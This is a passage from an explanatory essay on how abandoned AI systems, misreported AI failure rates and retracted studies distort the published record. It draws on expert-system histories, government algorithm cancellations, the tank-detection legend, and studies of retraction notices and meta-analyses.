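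People can also gain from correcting a false claim. The international press quoted Williamson and Tuomi, and Springer Nature credited Ingebrigtsen and Lukic with prompting the retraction. Acemoglu and Autor reported their concerns although they had publicly praised the preprint, perhaps because they would have lost more if someone else had exposed it first.

These rewards depend on the claim being famous. MIT said it asked for the withdrawal partly because of the preprint's prominence, and The BS Detector's writer thinks the paper would have passed peer review if it had attracted less attention. A false claim about an obscure AI product would bring its author less praise, but critics would also have less reason to spend weeks checking the data.

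## The view that abandoned systems leave no record

When an organisation starts using an AI system, the people who built it usually have results to show and a reason to publish them. By the time the organisation stops using it, they may have moved to other jobs, and their employer has little to gain from publishing an article about the system's end. On this view, even an author who searches carefully will find a report of the launch and nothing later to contradict it.

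Academic conferences can widen the gap between how often deployments and abandonments are recorded. Senator (2026) reports in *Implications for AI Research* that the Innovative Applications of AI conference accepted only papers about deployed systems from its start in 1989 until 1997. Senator's yearly counts for that period total 159 papers. Each gave later authors an account of a system in use that they could cite, but nobody had to write a second paper when the owner switched the system off.

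### What happened to the expert systems of the 1980s

In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Engineers interviewed the specialists, turned their answers into rules, ran the program on test cases and corrected the rules that caused mistakes.

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used telephone calls to trace expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were still thriving. If closed firms were harder to reach, the true share of systems still thriving was even lower.

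If the systems disappeared at a steady rate, a loss of two-thirds in five years means that about 20% of those remaining disappeared each year (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An author who relied on a three-year-old article to write that one of these systems "is in use" would have been right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Today's AI products could be disappearing at a very different rate.

Someone who read only publications would have formed a much more favorable picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, a literature survey published a year after Gill's study, "found records of 440 expert systems in use", and its abstract calls such systems "indispensable tools for effective management". But an article from 1987 can show only that a company was using a system that year. The figure of 440 counts reported launches, and some of those systems were probably no longer in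 use when the survey appeared.

Gill concluded that most of the short-lived systems had not missed their technical or economic targets. More often, users did not accept the system, the developers left, the handover to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996), a later study of systems from the same period, found that long-term use also depended on how a system changed its users' work, such as whether it affected their sense of control. Industry pioneers gave partly similar reasons for the decline of firms that sold expert systems. In a discussion transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, they mentioned management and revenue models, but also a lack of standards and the complexity of the products.

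Technical and managerial causes are not easy to separate. If a company cannot keep a program running after its developer leaves, one could blame the company for losing the developer or the program for being hard to maintain. People who built or sponsored a system may prefer to blame the company.

### XCON

The best-known expert system of the period was XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation, a US computer maker, sold its VAX machines as separate parts, and customers sometimes received hardware without the right cables or software. XCON worked out a complete configuration for each order. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University described it under the name R1 in a conference paper in 1980, the year Digital began using it.

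According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems explained that XCON had cut months from delivery times. Digital boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

It is much harder to find out how XCON ended. Digital reportedly discontinued it in the early 1990s, but there seems to be no good source for the date or the reason. Even the Communications of the ACM column on the collapse of the expert systems industry gives no date. In 1999, apparently several years after XCON was discontinued, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave McDermott's 1980 paper its Classic Paper Award.

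Digital probably had some reason for dropping XCON other than the usual explanation, that it became too expensive to maintain. The program began with 480 rules and had 6,200 by 1987, about half of which changed every year. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Even at a generous $200,000 a person, they would have cost about $12 million a year, far less than the savings Digital claimed. Maintenance could still be the reason if those savings were exaggerated or the costs rose sharply after 1989.

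XCON still has a reputation as a success. Senator calls it "an often cited example of an early expert system success". *A brief history of AI* (2021) describes it as the first successful commercial expert system and credits it with $40 million of added revenue in nearly four years. That looks like a garbled version of Digital's claim of savings of more than $40 million a year.

Even so, XCON did its job for about a decade, as far as anyone can tell, and an author who cites it as a success of the 1980s is right. The citation is misleading when an author uses it to argue that such systems last, or that an ordinary company would benefit as Digital did. Few companies could afford a maintenance team of that size.

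### Government systems that were cancelled

One might expect governments to leave better records than companies, because auditors, courts and legislators examine what they do. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where government agencies had paused or cancelled automated decision systems, meaning technical systems that help or replace human decision-makers. In 2020 they asked researchers and civil society organisations in several countries for examples, and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They found 61 cases: 33 in North America, 21 in Europe (including 10 in the UK) and 7 in Australia and New Zealand.

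Only 31 of these 61 cases involved systems that agencies had put into use and then cancelled, so 61 is not a count of failed deployments. Another nine ended after a pilot or test, and three ended during development or investigation. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues classed these as pre-emptive, but warn that some police forces may already have tried the technology.

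Most cases had more than one cause, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agency's concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
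| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Doubts about whether the system worked appear in half of Redden and colleagues' cases, whereas Gill found that poor technical performance was seldom the main reason systems were abandoned. Public agencies in the 2010s may have bought worse systems than companies did in the 1980s. The difference may also come from how the studies found their cases. Gill started with a list of launched systems and followed them forward, while Redden and colleagues started with endings that somebody had heard about. People are more likely to hear about a public argument over whether a system works than about a developer's resignation.

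Even for well-known cases, information was sometimes hard to get. Redden and colleagues studied 12 systems in depth, including a program that police in Durham, England, used from 2016 to 2020 to assess the risk of harm. They interviewed 23 people, but for some systems they struggled to find anyone who would talk and relied heavily on published material. Their collection is also of little help with medical AI, since only one of the 61 cases was in health.

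### How campaigns end an algorithm

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied how organisations abandon algorithms because of the harm they do or might do. It examined 40 systems that critics wanted gone, of which 24 had been abandoned and the rest were still in use. Most of the abandoned systems had already been deployed.

The researchers built a timeline for each case and identified six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can overlap or repeat. People notice a problem, gather evidence about it, publicise their findings and press the owner to respond. The owner, or an authority such as a court, decides what to do, and in some cases the system ends.

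In Arkansas, for example, the state introduced an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, could receive. Many lost hours, including one person who asked officials to turn the algorithm off and return to assessments by people after nobody at the state could explain the cut. Officials resisted, lawyers and reporters took up the issue, and the state dropped RUGS about three years later, after a court invalidated it.

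Anyone who searches for RUGS today can find court records and news stories, because the campaign that ended it produced them. A company that drops a product because of poor sales goes through none of the public phases. Johnson and colleagues would not count this as a case of abandonment, because their definition requires harm or potential harm.

Whether a system is still in use can depend on where it was deployed. Dozens of US police departments used PredPol, a program for predicting where crimes will happen, and some dropped it while others kept it. An article about its end in Los Angeles therefore wouldn't show whether other departments still used it, nor would one department's continued use show that Los Angeles had kept it.

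### Why public endings are unusual

Both collections leave out most endings that nobody reported. Redden and colleagues say that their list may not be exhaustive and that they wanted to know what the public could easily access. Johnson and colleagues drew many of their cases from databases of AI incidents, then chose ones with enough public documents to build a timeline. They suspect that owners sometimes had other motives not shown in those documents, such as financial projections or pressure from shareholders.

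This kind of selection can make scandals seem a much more common cause of shutdowns than they are. Suppose that governments shut down 1,000 systems, 50 of them after a scandal and 950 quietly. Researchers who rely on news reports and experts might find 80% of the scandals but only 2% of the quiet shutdowns. Their list would then contain 40 scandals and 19 quiet shutdowns, so scandals would make up 68% of it, although they caused only 5% of all the shutdowns.

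The actual figures fit this pattern but do not prove it. Of the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after putting them into use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 cases involved investigative or critical media coverage. At most 13 ended without any of these. These figures do not show that most government systems survive until a journalist or a judge gets involved.

Because of the same bias, an author who searches and finds no news of a system's end has weak evidence that it still runs, since most endings may never make the news. The author has stronger evidence that the system did not end in a scandal.

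Redden and colleagues blame part of the problem on the lack of government registers, public lists of where and how agencies use automated systems. Without them, they could not be certain which patterns in their data were real. A register of current systems would only partly solve this, because if agencies delete entries when they shut systems down, an author who finds no entry cannot tell whether the system ended or was never listed. To help authors check old claims, a register would have to keep each entry and record the date and reason for the shutdown.

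Agencies are most likely to be vague about why a program ended. "No longer required" could describe a program that never worked or one whose task no longer existed. A short standard list of reasons, such as poor performance, cost, legal problems or replacement, would help, especially if the entry also linked to any evaluation.

### Ended or failed?

One objection is that many of the missing accounts of how systems ended would not change anyone's mind, since organisations also drop or replace systems that work. Senator notes that rule-based processing, the core of expert systems, became a feature of Oracle and other databases. Several companies that sold expert systems disappeared through takeovers.

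Nokia's experience shows how poorly survival and success can match. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, look back at eight systems that Nokia's research centre developed from 1986 onwards. They had helped to build them and so had a stake in the story, but they describe the problems frankly. Four of the eight show the possible combinations:

| System | Purpose | Use by 2002 | How well it worked |
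|---|---|---|---|
| DXLib | Finding information in equipment manuals | Still in use | Well enough that Nokia offered it with its equipment |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Ended around 1997 | Handled several hundred deliveries, though slowly |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Ended in 1996 | Could not produce enough kinds of cable, and users found its designs hard to adjust |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface remained | The rules for automatic design were too hard to maintain |

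DXCON did much the same job for telephone exchanges as XCON did for computers. Nokia stopped using it when the company's business in fixed telephone exchanges became less important. That doesn't show that DXCON failed, and a paper from the early 1990s that described it as a success would still be right.

RFT could mislead an author in the opposite way. Someone who asked in 2002 whether it was still in use would have heard that it was, because its drawing tool survived as part of a circuit simulator. The ambitious part, meant to capture experienced engineers' knowledge and design circuits automatically, had not worked out.

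A status check therefore has to establish why a system ended, or which part of it survives. That takes inside knowledge, which even insiders may lack. For two of the eight systems, a project planner and a program for assessing farm loans, Nurminen and colleagues put a question mark after "today" in the lifetime column. If the people who built a system do not know whether anyone still uses it, an outside author has little chance of finding out from the literature. Nurminen and colleagues also point out that published descriptions usually cover prototypes or systems only recently put into use, too early for many of the problems to appear.

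### How much silence explains

This view is hard to test because its strongest examples are systems whose endings nobody can find. The better-known cases support it only partly. XCON's end is poorly documented, but Gill's 1995 study in a leading journal described how expert systems in general had fared. Newspapers reported the end of Watson for Oncology, and researchers publicly analyzed the errors of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches. A missing record therefore doesn't explain why some authors still present such systems as successes.

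Researchers could measure how often abandoned systems leave no public record by extending Gill's survey to newer systems. They would contact the organisations described in a set of papers about deployed AI and find out which systems had ended and why. Other researchers, given only the papers, would then search for public accounts of those endings. If they found most of them, authors would have little excuse for citing the abandoned systems as successes. If they found few, more careful checking would not help much, and owners would need to start publishing what happened to their systems. The study would need papers from several years and conferences, because Innovative Applications of AI had only nine papers on deployed applications in 2025, compared with 30 in 1989.

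## The view that the harm is small, and what happens when withdrawn studies are removed

A sceptic could accept the explanations so far and still doubt that the problem matters much. Many citations to discredited work are legitimate, and citations to old retracted papers dwindle. Authors also repeat unsupported claims that AI fails, so readers may not end up too optimistic about AI. Even when a review relies on a bad study, its conclusion might be the same without it.

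### Legitimate and fading citations

Hsiao and Schneider do not object to appropriate citations of retracted papers. Of the 722 passages they found that acknowledged a retraction, 62 used the paper as an example of problematic science, 35 explained why the citing authors had excluded it, and 33 treated it as an object of study. Another 24 warned that an earlier review or guideline had included it, and 10 corrected it. These 164 passages clearly do not cite the retracted papers as support, but they make up only about 1% of the 13,252 post-retraction passages in the study.

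The view that the harm is small therefore depends on the 12,530 unsorted passages that did not mention the retraction. Many may be harmless, such as those that borrow a method or give background.

Most retracted papers also attract few citations after they are retracted. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, the median paper had two after the year of its retraction, and three-quarters had no more than six. One paper had 844, so a small number of papers can cause much of the harm.

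Age and the data's cut-off date may explain most of the apparent decline in citations to retracted papers. Hsiao and Schneider called a paper active in a given year if anyone cited it in that year or later. The active share of retracted papers fell from 80% in 2013 to 25% in 2020. But the data ended in August 2020, so a paper cited in 2019 and 2021 would count as inactive in 2020. The active share of unretracted papers also fell, from 60% to 26%.

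Fading also matters less once a claim has moved into a review that authors go on citing.

### The 80% and 95% failure rates

People can repeat bad news about AI as carelessly as good news. In 2024, the US policy research organisation RAND published a study of why AI projects fail, based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. News outlets mostly reported a different point, that more than 80% of AI projects fail.

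RAND cited the estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail but did not measure it. Its interviews with 65 experts can reveal common causes of failure, but not what share of all projects fail. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly attributes the figure to "research cited by RAND", while Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presents it as a result of RAND's own research.

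The comparison changed too. ITPro reports that AI projects fail at twice the rate of other technology projects, while Tom's Hardware compares them with "non-AI technology-related startups", which are companies, not projects. The headline of TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* adds that most AI projects flop "within 12 months". Even the careful version is hard to interpret without a definition of failure, because failure could mean anything from a cancelled project to one that works but doesn't pay for itself.

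The 95% figure comes from NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Their summary announces that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The nearest thing to supporting data is a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

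| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% seems to be every organisation outside the bottom-right cell. If all the percentages are shares of the same organisations, it is made up of 40% that never investigated a task-specific tool, 40% that investigated one but didn't pilot it, and 15% that piloted one without success. In that case, 75% of pilots of these tools failed (15 out of 20), compared with 20% of chatbot pilots (10 out of 50).

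These percentages may be based on very few organisations. If they refer to the 52 organisations in the interviews, about ten had piloted a task-specific tool and two or three had succeeded. Challapally and colleagues describe the figures as "directionally accurate" and note that sample sizes varied.

The lack of a success also does not mean zero return. MIT NANDA counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool with a modest benefit would count as a failure. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this point in a post quoted at length in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025). He found no further support for the 95% figure and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

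Journalists turned the figure into a simple failure rate. Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune's *MIT report* that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) said that investors had taken the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was "not exactly what the research said". Its headline still repeated the 95% figure. The confusion started in the report's own summary, which switches from organisations to pilots within a few lines.

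People can also profit from bad news. MIT NANDA develops technology that lets AI agents work together, and its report presents that technology as part of the solution to the failures it describes. Raynovich sees an obvious agenda in this, but his own firm is building a database of successful corporate AI projects, which he admits is biased towards success.

Other surveys give very different numbers. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, double the share a year earlier. The other 69% had not necessarily failed, since some may still have been in development. Many AI projects clearly disappoint, but neither the 80% nor the 95% figure reliably measures how many.

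### The neural network that detected the weather

Writers on AI safety often cite the failure of a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network made no mistakes, even on photographs the researchers had kept back for testing, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

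Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, told the story this way in 2008 and added that he had never found its source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, shows that they differ in almost every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and in some versions they appear on sunny days instead of cloudy ones. In one version, the network responds to a difference in how the film was developed rather than to the weather.

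The oldest printed version in the collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend". In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus retold it without calling it a legend. A later computing textbook stated as fact that the US military had run the project. Fraser (1998) wrote that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". Jeff Kaufman describes in *Detecting Tanks* how he found Fraser's version while looking for the story's source.

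The best clue to the story's origin is a 2013 email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin to Yudkowsky, quoted in *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He said afterwards that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. The email doesn't mention anyone checking whether he was right. People who retold the story may have turned his suggestion into a finding.

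At about that time, Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall of Philco-Ford worked on a real project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their team's early studies describe a processing step that removes overall brightness, which would have made Fredkin's explanation unlikely. The essay suggests that Fredkin heard a talk about this project. That is a guess, because his email doesn't name the speaker. If it is right, people have spent decades citing a promising system as a failure.

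The AI Incident Database lists the story as *Incident 29*, among real cases of harm from AI, but warns that it is "potentially apocryphal". According to a note in the AI Incident Database (2022), its editors reclassified the story as an "issue" in 2022, after adopting a new definition of an incident.

The essay includes a similar case with a known source. Researchers deliberately trained a poor image classifier, which identified wolves by the snow behind them, to see whether people would notice. A 2017 article described the flaw as an accident.

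Fraser has a point that the lesson doesn't depend on the story, since image classifiers can rely on irrelevant features of their training data. But an invented case provides no evidence about how often this happens or which tests would catch it. The essay recommends using real examples instead.

False claims of failure weaken the idea that the literature simply favours AI. But they don't cancel out false claims of success, because the two usually concern different systems. For example, a hospital manager could wrongly believe both that Watson for Oncology improved treatment and that 95% of AI pilots fail.

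### Removing retracted trials from meta-analyses

Researchers can test whether a conclusion depends on withdrawn studies by removing them and recalculating. The largest such test is the VITALITY study of medical trials, which Xu, Fan and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2025 as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*.

The researchers searched the Retraction Watch database and found 1,330 retracted trials that had assigned people to treatments at random. Google Scholar and Scopus listed 82,398 citations to these trials. The researchers screened the citing papers and identified 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of the trials in a meta-analysis. A systematic review follows a set procedure for finding and selecting studies. These reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses, because one review often has a separate meta-analysis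 for each of several outcomes.

Two groups of trained student volunteers copied out the data independently and agreed 95.6% of the time. The researchers first tried to reproduce each original result, to check that they had the right data and method, and succeeded for 3,902 of the meta-analyses. They then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculation.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
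|---|---|
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance changed | 20.6% |
| Both changed | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four out of five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their statistical significance when the retracted trials were removed. Three-quarters of the retracted trials were never included in these meta-analyses. In the typical affected meta-analysis, only one trial in six had been retracted. These figures support the view that the harm is usually small.

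The exceptions can still matter to patients. Xu and colleagues traced the most seriously affected meta-analyses to 68 reviews and found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on those reviews. But a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. In a 2006 review of drugs for nausea, patients on droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than patients on granisetron. When the researchers removed the retracted trials, only 3 of 19 remained and the difference disappeared. The guideline they checked had not used that result. The same review had pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness. All eight had been retracted, leaving no evidence, yet the guideline called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established".

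Cases like the dizziness result may account for many of the worst changes. Xu and colleagues treated a meta-analysis as substantially affected if no trials were left, which was true of 205 of the original 4,095. They counted 218 substantially affected meta-analyses in total. It may therefore be fairly rare for a pooled result to reverse while sound trials remain.

Another limitation is that removing any trial, even a sound one, can change a result. With fewer patients, the estimate becomes less certain and can lose statistical significance. Removing sound trials of similar size would show how often this happens. Xu and colleagues compared trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, and found similar rates of change. However, the percentages and confidence intervals they give for the second group match those for an unrelated group, meta-analyses of treatment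 benefits. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison is hard to trust.

Only 38% of the 847 reviews appeared after a journal had retracted one of their trials. The other 62% were published before there was a retraction notice to find.

A smaller study found much greater dependence on retracted work. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues identified 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited at least one of 27 retracted trials as evidence. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88 (51%), 39 of them substantially.

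All 27 trials came from one research group working on osteoporosis and neurology, so a review of either subject could easily have included several of them. Avenell and colleagues also estimated the likely effect instead of recalculating each result, although two researchers made the judgments independently. The 51% therefore illustrates how much damage one prolific group can do to a field, and shouldn't be applied to retracted trials in general. Avenell and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Fanelli and others in which retractions had little influence on 50 meta-analyses, though Fanelli's group expected the effect to vary by subject.

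### A pooled estimate with and without one study

These differences depend a lot on how many studies a meta-analysis includes. In VITALITY, the odds that removing the retracted trials would reverse a result were about 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 studies as for those of 20 or more.

To see why, suppose that four hospitals have studied Larkspur, the imaginary sepsis alarm from earlier, and that a journal later retracts Hale's study. Hale had reported that deaths fell from 25% to 20% of patients, a drop of 5 percentage points. In a simple meta-analysis, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise studies count for more.

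| Invented study | Fall in deaths (percentage points) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Second hospital | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Third hospital | −2 (deaths rose) | 2 | 0.25 |
| Fourth hospital | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

The pooled estimate is the weighted average:

(1 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 4.2, so Larkspur appears to save lives. Without Hale, the estimate is:

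(0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 ≈ −0.3

Without Hale, the interval runs from −2.6 to 1.9, and the apparent benefit disappears. Hale carried 57% of the weight. If there had been 20 other hospitals of the same size instead of three, Hale would have carried 17%, and removing it would have changed the estimate much less.

The result also depends on the method. Because the results of these four studies differ so much, many reviewers would choose a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between hospitals and so weights the studies more equally. A common version gives an estimate of about 1.3, with an interval from −2.2 to 4.8. A reviewer who used it would not have found clear evidence of a benefit, even with Hale's study included.

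### Why medical trials may be a poor guide to AI

When AI researchers do pool results, they often have few studies, so each one affects the result more. The meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology included nine studies, and its result depended heavily on which of one hospital's figures it used. A meta-analysis can also be unreliable itself, as with the retracted one on ChatGPT in education.

Many reviews of AI describe systems one after another or list them in tables, without pooling their results. VITALITY excluded these reviews because they contain no estimate to recalculate. Their influence depends on the overall impression they give. One famous success may impress readers more than a dozen modest studies, or readers may skip over it, and there is no formula for calculating its influence.

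Medical trials also differ from AI studies because a drug stays the same compound from one trial to the next, while developers keep changing their software. A sound study of a system's 2019 version may therefore be a poor guide to the version on sale now, even if nobody has retracted the study.

The removal test can still be applied roughly to descriptive reviews, and it would give very different results for two of those discussed earlier. Tiwari and colleagues cover many systems, so deleting Watson for Oncology from their tables would probably leave their general conclusions intact. Deleting it from the July 2026 review of decision support for cancer teams would remove nearly half of the studies and leave much less evidence for the conclusions.

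## Whether notices change what authors cite

Recalculating a published review takes a lot of work, so it would be better if authors didn't cite discredited studies in the first place. If authors cite these studies only because they haven't heard about the problem, telling them should reduce the citations. Researchers have tested this with retracted papers, in two randomised trials and several comparisons of citation counts, but apparently not with failed AI systems.

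### A quarter of a million emails

*Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports the larger trial of *RetractoBot*, the Bennett Institute project that emails people who have cited retracted papers. Researchers at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 7,958 retracted PubMed articles published since 2000 to a group whose citing authors would get an email, and 7,963 to a control group whose citing authors would not. They delivered 246,749 emails between January 8 and February 7, 2024. They then waited three months to let papers already in press appear, and counted new citations from May 8, 2024 to May 7, 2025.

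The emails made no detectable difference. The citation rate was 0.007 lower in the email group (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041), but the abstract gives no unit. If the figure means citations per article over the year, the emails prevented about 56 citations (0.007 × 7,958), and probably no more than about 440. If it is on the logarithmic scale that this kind of statistical model uses, the interval runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 4%. A large effect is very unlikely on either reading.

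The emails also asked authors whether they had known about the retractions. Of the 15,667 who answered, 12,631 (80.6%) said they had not known about any of those listed in their email. This is the most direct evidence that news of retractions doesn't reach authors, but there was only about one answer for every 16 emails, and someone who had knowingly cited a retracted paper had little reason to admit it. Many respondents had also presumably cited the paper before its retraction. For these reasons, the survey can't show how many of the people who cite a paper after its retraction are unaware of it.

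Most respondents had not known about the retraction until the researchers told them, yet citations stayed the same. Ignorance could still explain the citations, because the emails went only to people who had already cited the paper, and most of the next year's citations probably came from other people. Suppose that earlier citers would write 5% of a retracted paper's new citations, and that 80% of them don't know about the retraction. If the emails reached everyone who didn't know, and they all stopped citing the paper, its citations would fall by only 4%. The trial could easily have missed a fall that small.

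Three months is also a short wait, since a manuscript finished before the email may take a year or more to appear. The Bennett Institute planned a second count after 24 months, which would partly solve this. DeVito and colleagues suggest that reference managers, which increasingly warn users about retractions, may already be having an effect. But four out of five respondents had heard nothing, which would be odd if those warnings reached most people.

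A more informative analysis would track people instead of papers. Researchers could compare how often people cited a paper again after getting an email about it with how often people who had cited a paper in the control group cited that paper again. If ignorance is the main cause, the people who got emails should repeat the citation less often.

### Asking authors to correct their reviews

Avenell and colleagues asked for more than this in their own trial. They wanted authors to deal with retracted trials in the 88 published reviews and guidelines described earlier. Two of the publications already had corrections, so the researchers emailed about the other 86 in September and October 2020. They wrote to either one author or up to three, with or without the journal's editor, and tried up to three times if nobody replied.

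The researchers received replies about 44 of the 86 publications. Writing to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made almost no difference. One year later, only nine publications had a correction. Corrections were no more common when the researchers had written to more people or when the retracted trials mattered more to the findings, but with only nine corrections, any pattern would be hard to detect.

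For at least 35 publications, then, somebody replied to the email about the retractions but still had not published a correction a year later, so ignorance can't explain the missing corrections. But correcting a review is much harder than leaving a retracted trial out of a new one. It may mean recalculating the results, getting several co-authors to agree and persuading a journal to publish the changes, all for little credit. People who put off a correction would not necessarily cite the retracted trial again.

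Avenell and colleagues concluded that journals should mark affected publications until their authors resolve the problem. Cochrane has since introduced a system that doesn't depend on authors answering emails, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane reviews*. The system routinely checks whether any of Cochrane's more than 9,500 reviews rely on retracted studies, and has found dozens that do.

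### Notices that came after five years

Avenell and three other researchers also studied what happens when journals publish the warning themselves. Their 2026 preprint, described in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, covers 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. The same group had reported all 172 to the journals in 2019 because of irregular data, unethical conduct and other concerns. The journals retracted 23 and issued expressions of concern, which warn readers about unresolved doubts, for 38. They put some other notice on 41 and did nothing about 70.

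Citations rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined, in much the same pattern with or without a notice. On average, notices appeared five years after publication, close to the peak. Anyone who looked only at papers with notices would have seen citations fall soon afterwards and might have concluded that the notices caused the fall. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, found that interest in a paper's results on social media and news sites had also usually run out by the time of the retraction.

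The preprint's authors think their result applies widely because Asemi's trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, whose recommendations on retracted science came up earlier, is not so sure. The study focuses on one researcher, and it includes only 23 retractions, so it is mostly about milder notices. Some of these notices were also hard to find. In a comment below the article, the preprint's authors explain that Springer Nature and Thieme posted many notes on the papers' webpages that databases did not index, so an author searching a database would not have seen them. For these notes, the result is what the ignorance view predicts.

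### How much a retraction reduces citations

Retractions look more effective in larger samples. For *Self-correction in science*, Anton Kühberger and two co-authors counted citations to more than 3,000 retracted papers for up to five years before and after retraction. They compared the retracted papers with unretracted ones chosen at random from the same journals and years.

| Papers | Citations per year before | Citations per year after |
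|---|---|---|
| All retracted papers | 4.85 | 1.93 |
| Their controls | 3.88 | 4.73 |
| Retracted within two years of publication | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Their controls | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Retracted later | 5.46 | 2.15 |
| Their controls | 4.40 | 4.50 |

After retraction, the retracted papers had 59% fewer citations a year than their controls. The gap was 70% for early retractions and 52% for later ones.

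The papers retracted early received more citations per year after retraction than before, because at first hardly anyone had had time to cite them. Without the control papers, whose citations rose to about five per year, retraction would seem to have had no effect. The same lack of time may explain why, in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, about 30% of the retracted articles with any citations had more after retraction than before. The review also treats the growing number of citations since retraction as a sign that retraction did not reduce citation, but a running total cannot fall, even if retraction prevents most of the citations an article would otherwise have received.

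Delay alone doesn't explain why notices had so little effect on citations of Asemi's papers, since Kühberger found a large gap even for later retractions. The notices were also milder and less visible, which probably matters more. Chance may also play a part, because so few of Asemi's papers were retracted.

It is less clear how visible a notice has to be. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, articles with the word "retraction" in their titles did not have significantly fewer later citations than other retracted articles. But the median was only one citation in both groups, which left little room for a reduction.

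A comparison with patents gives stronger evidence that notices matter. In *When the use of bad data reveal a need for retraction* (Social Science Space, 2024), researchers found that citations to papers dropped steeply after retraction, while citations to patents containing the same incorrect information did not drop. They think this is because journals label retracted papers, whereas patents cannot be retracted. Another possible reason is that people often cite patents to establish who described an invention first, and for that purpose it may not matter whether the information is correct. Like the patents, articles about abandoned AI products carry no label.

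### Blogs and news coverage

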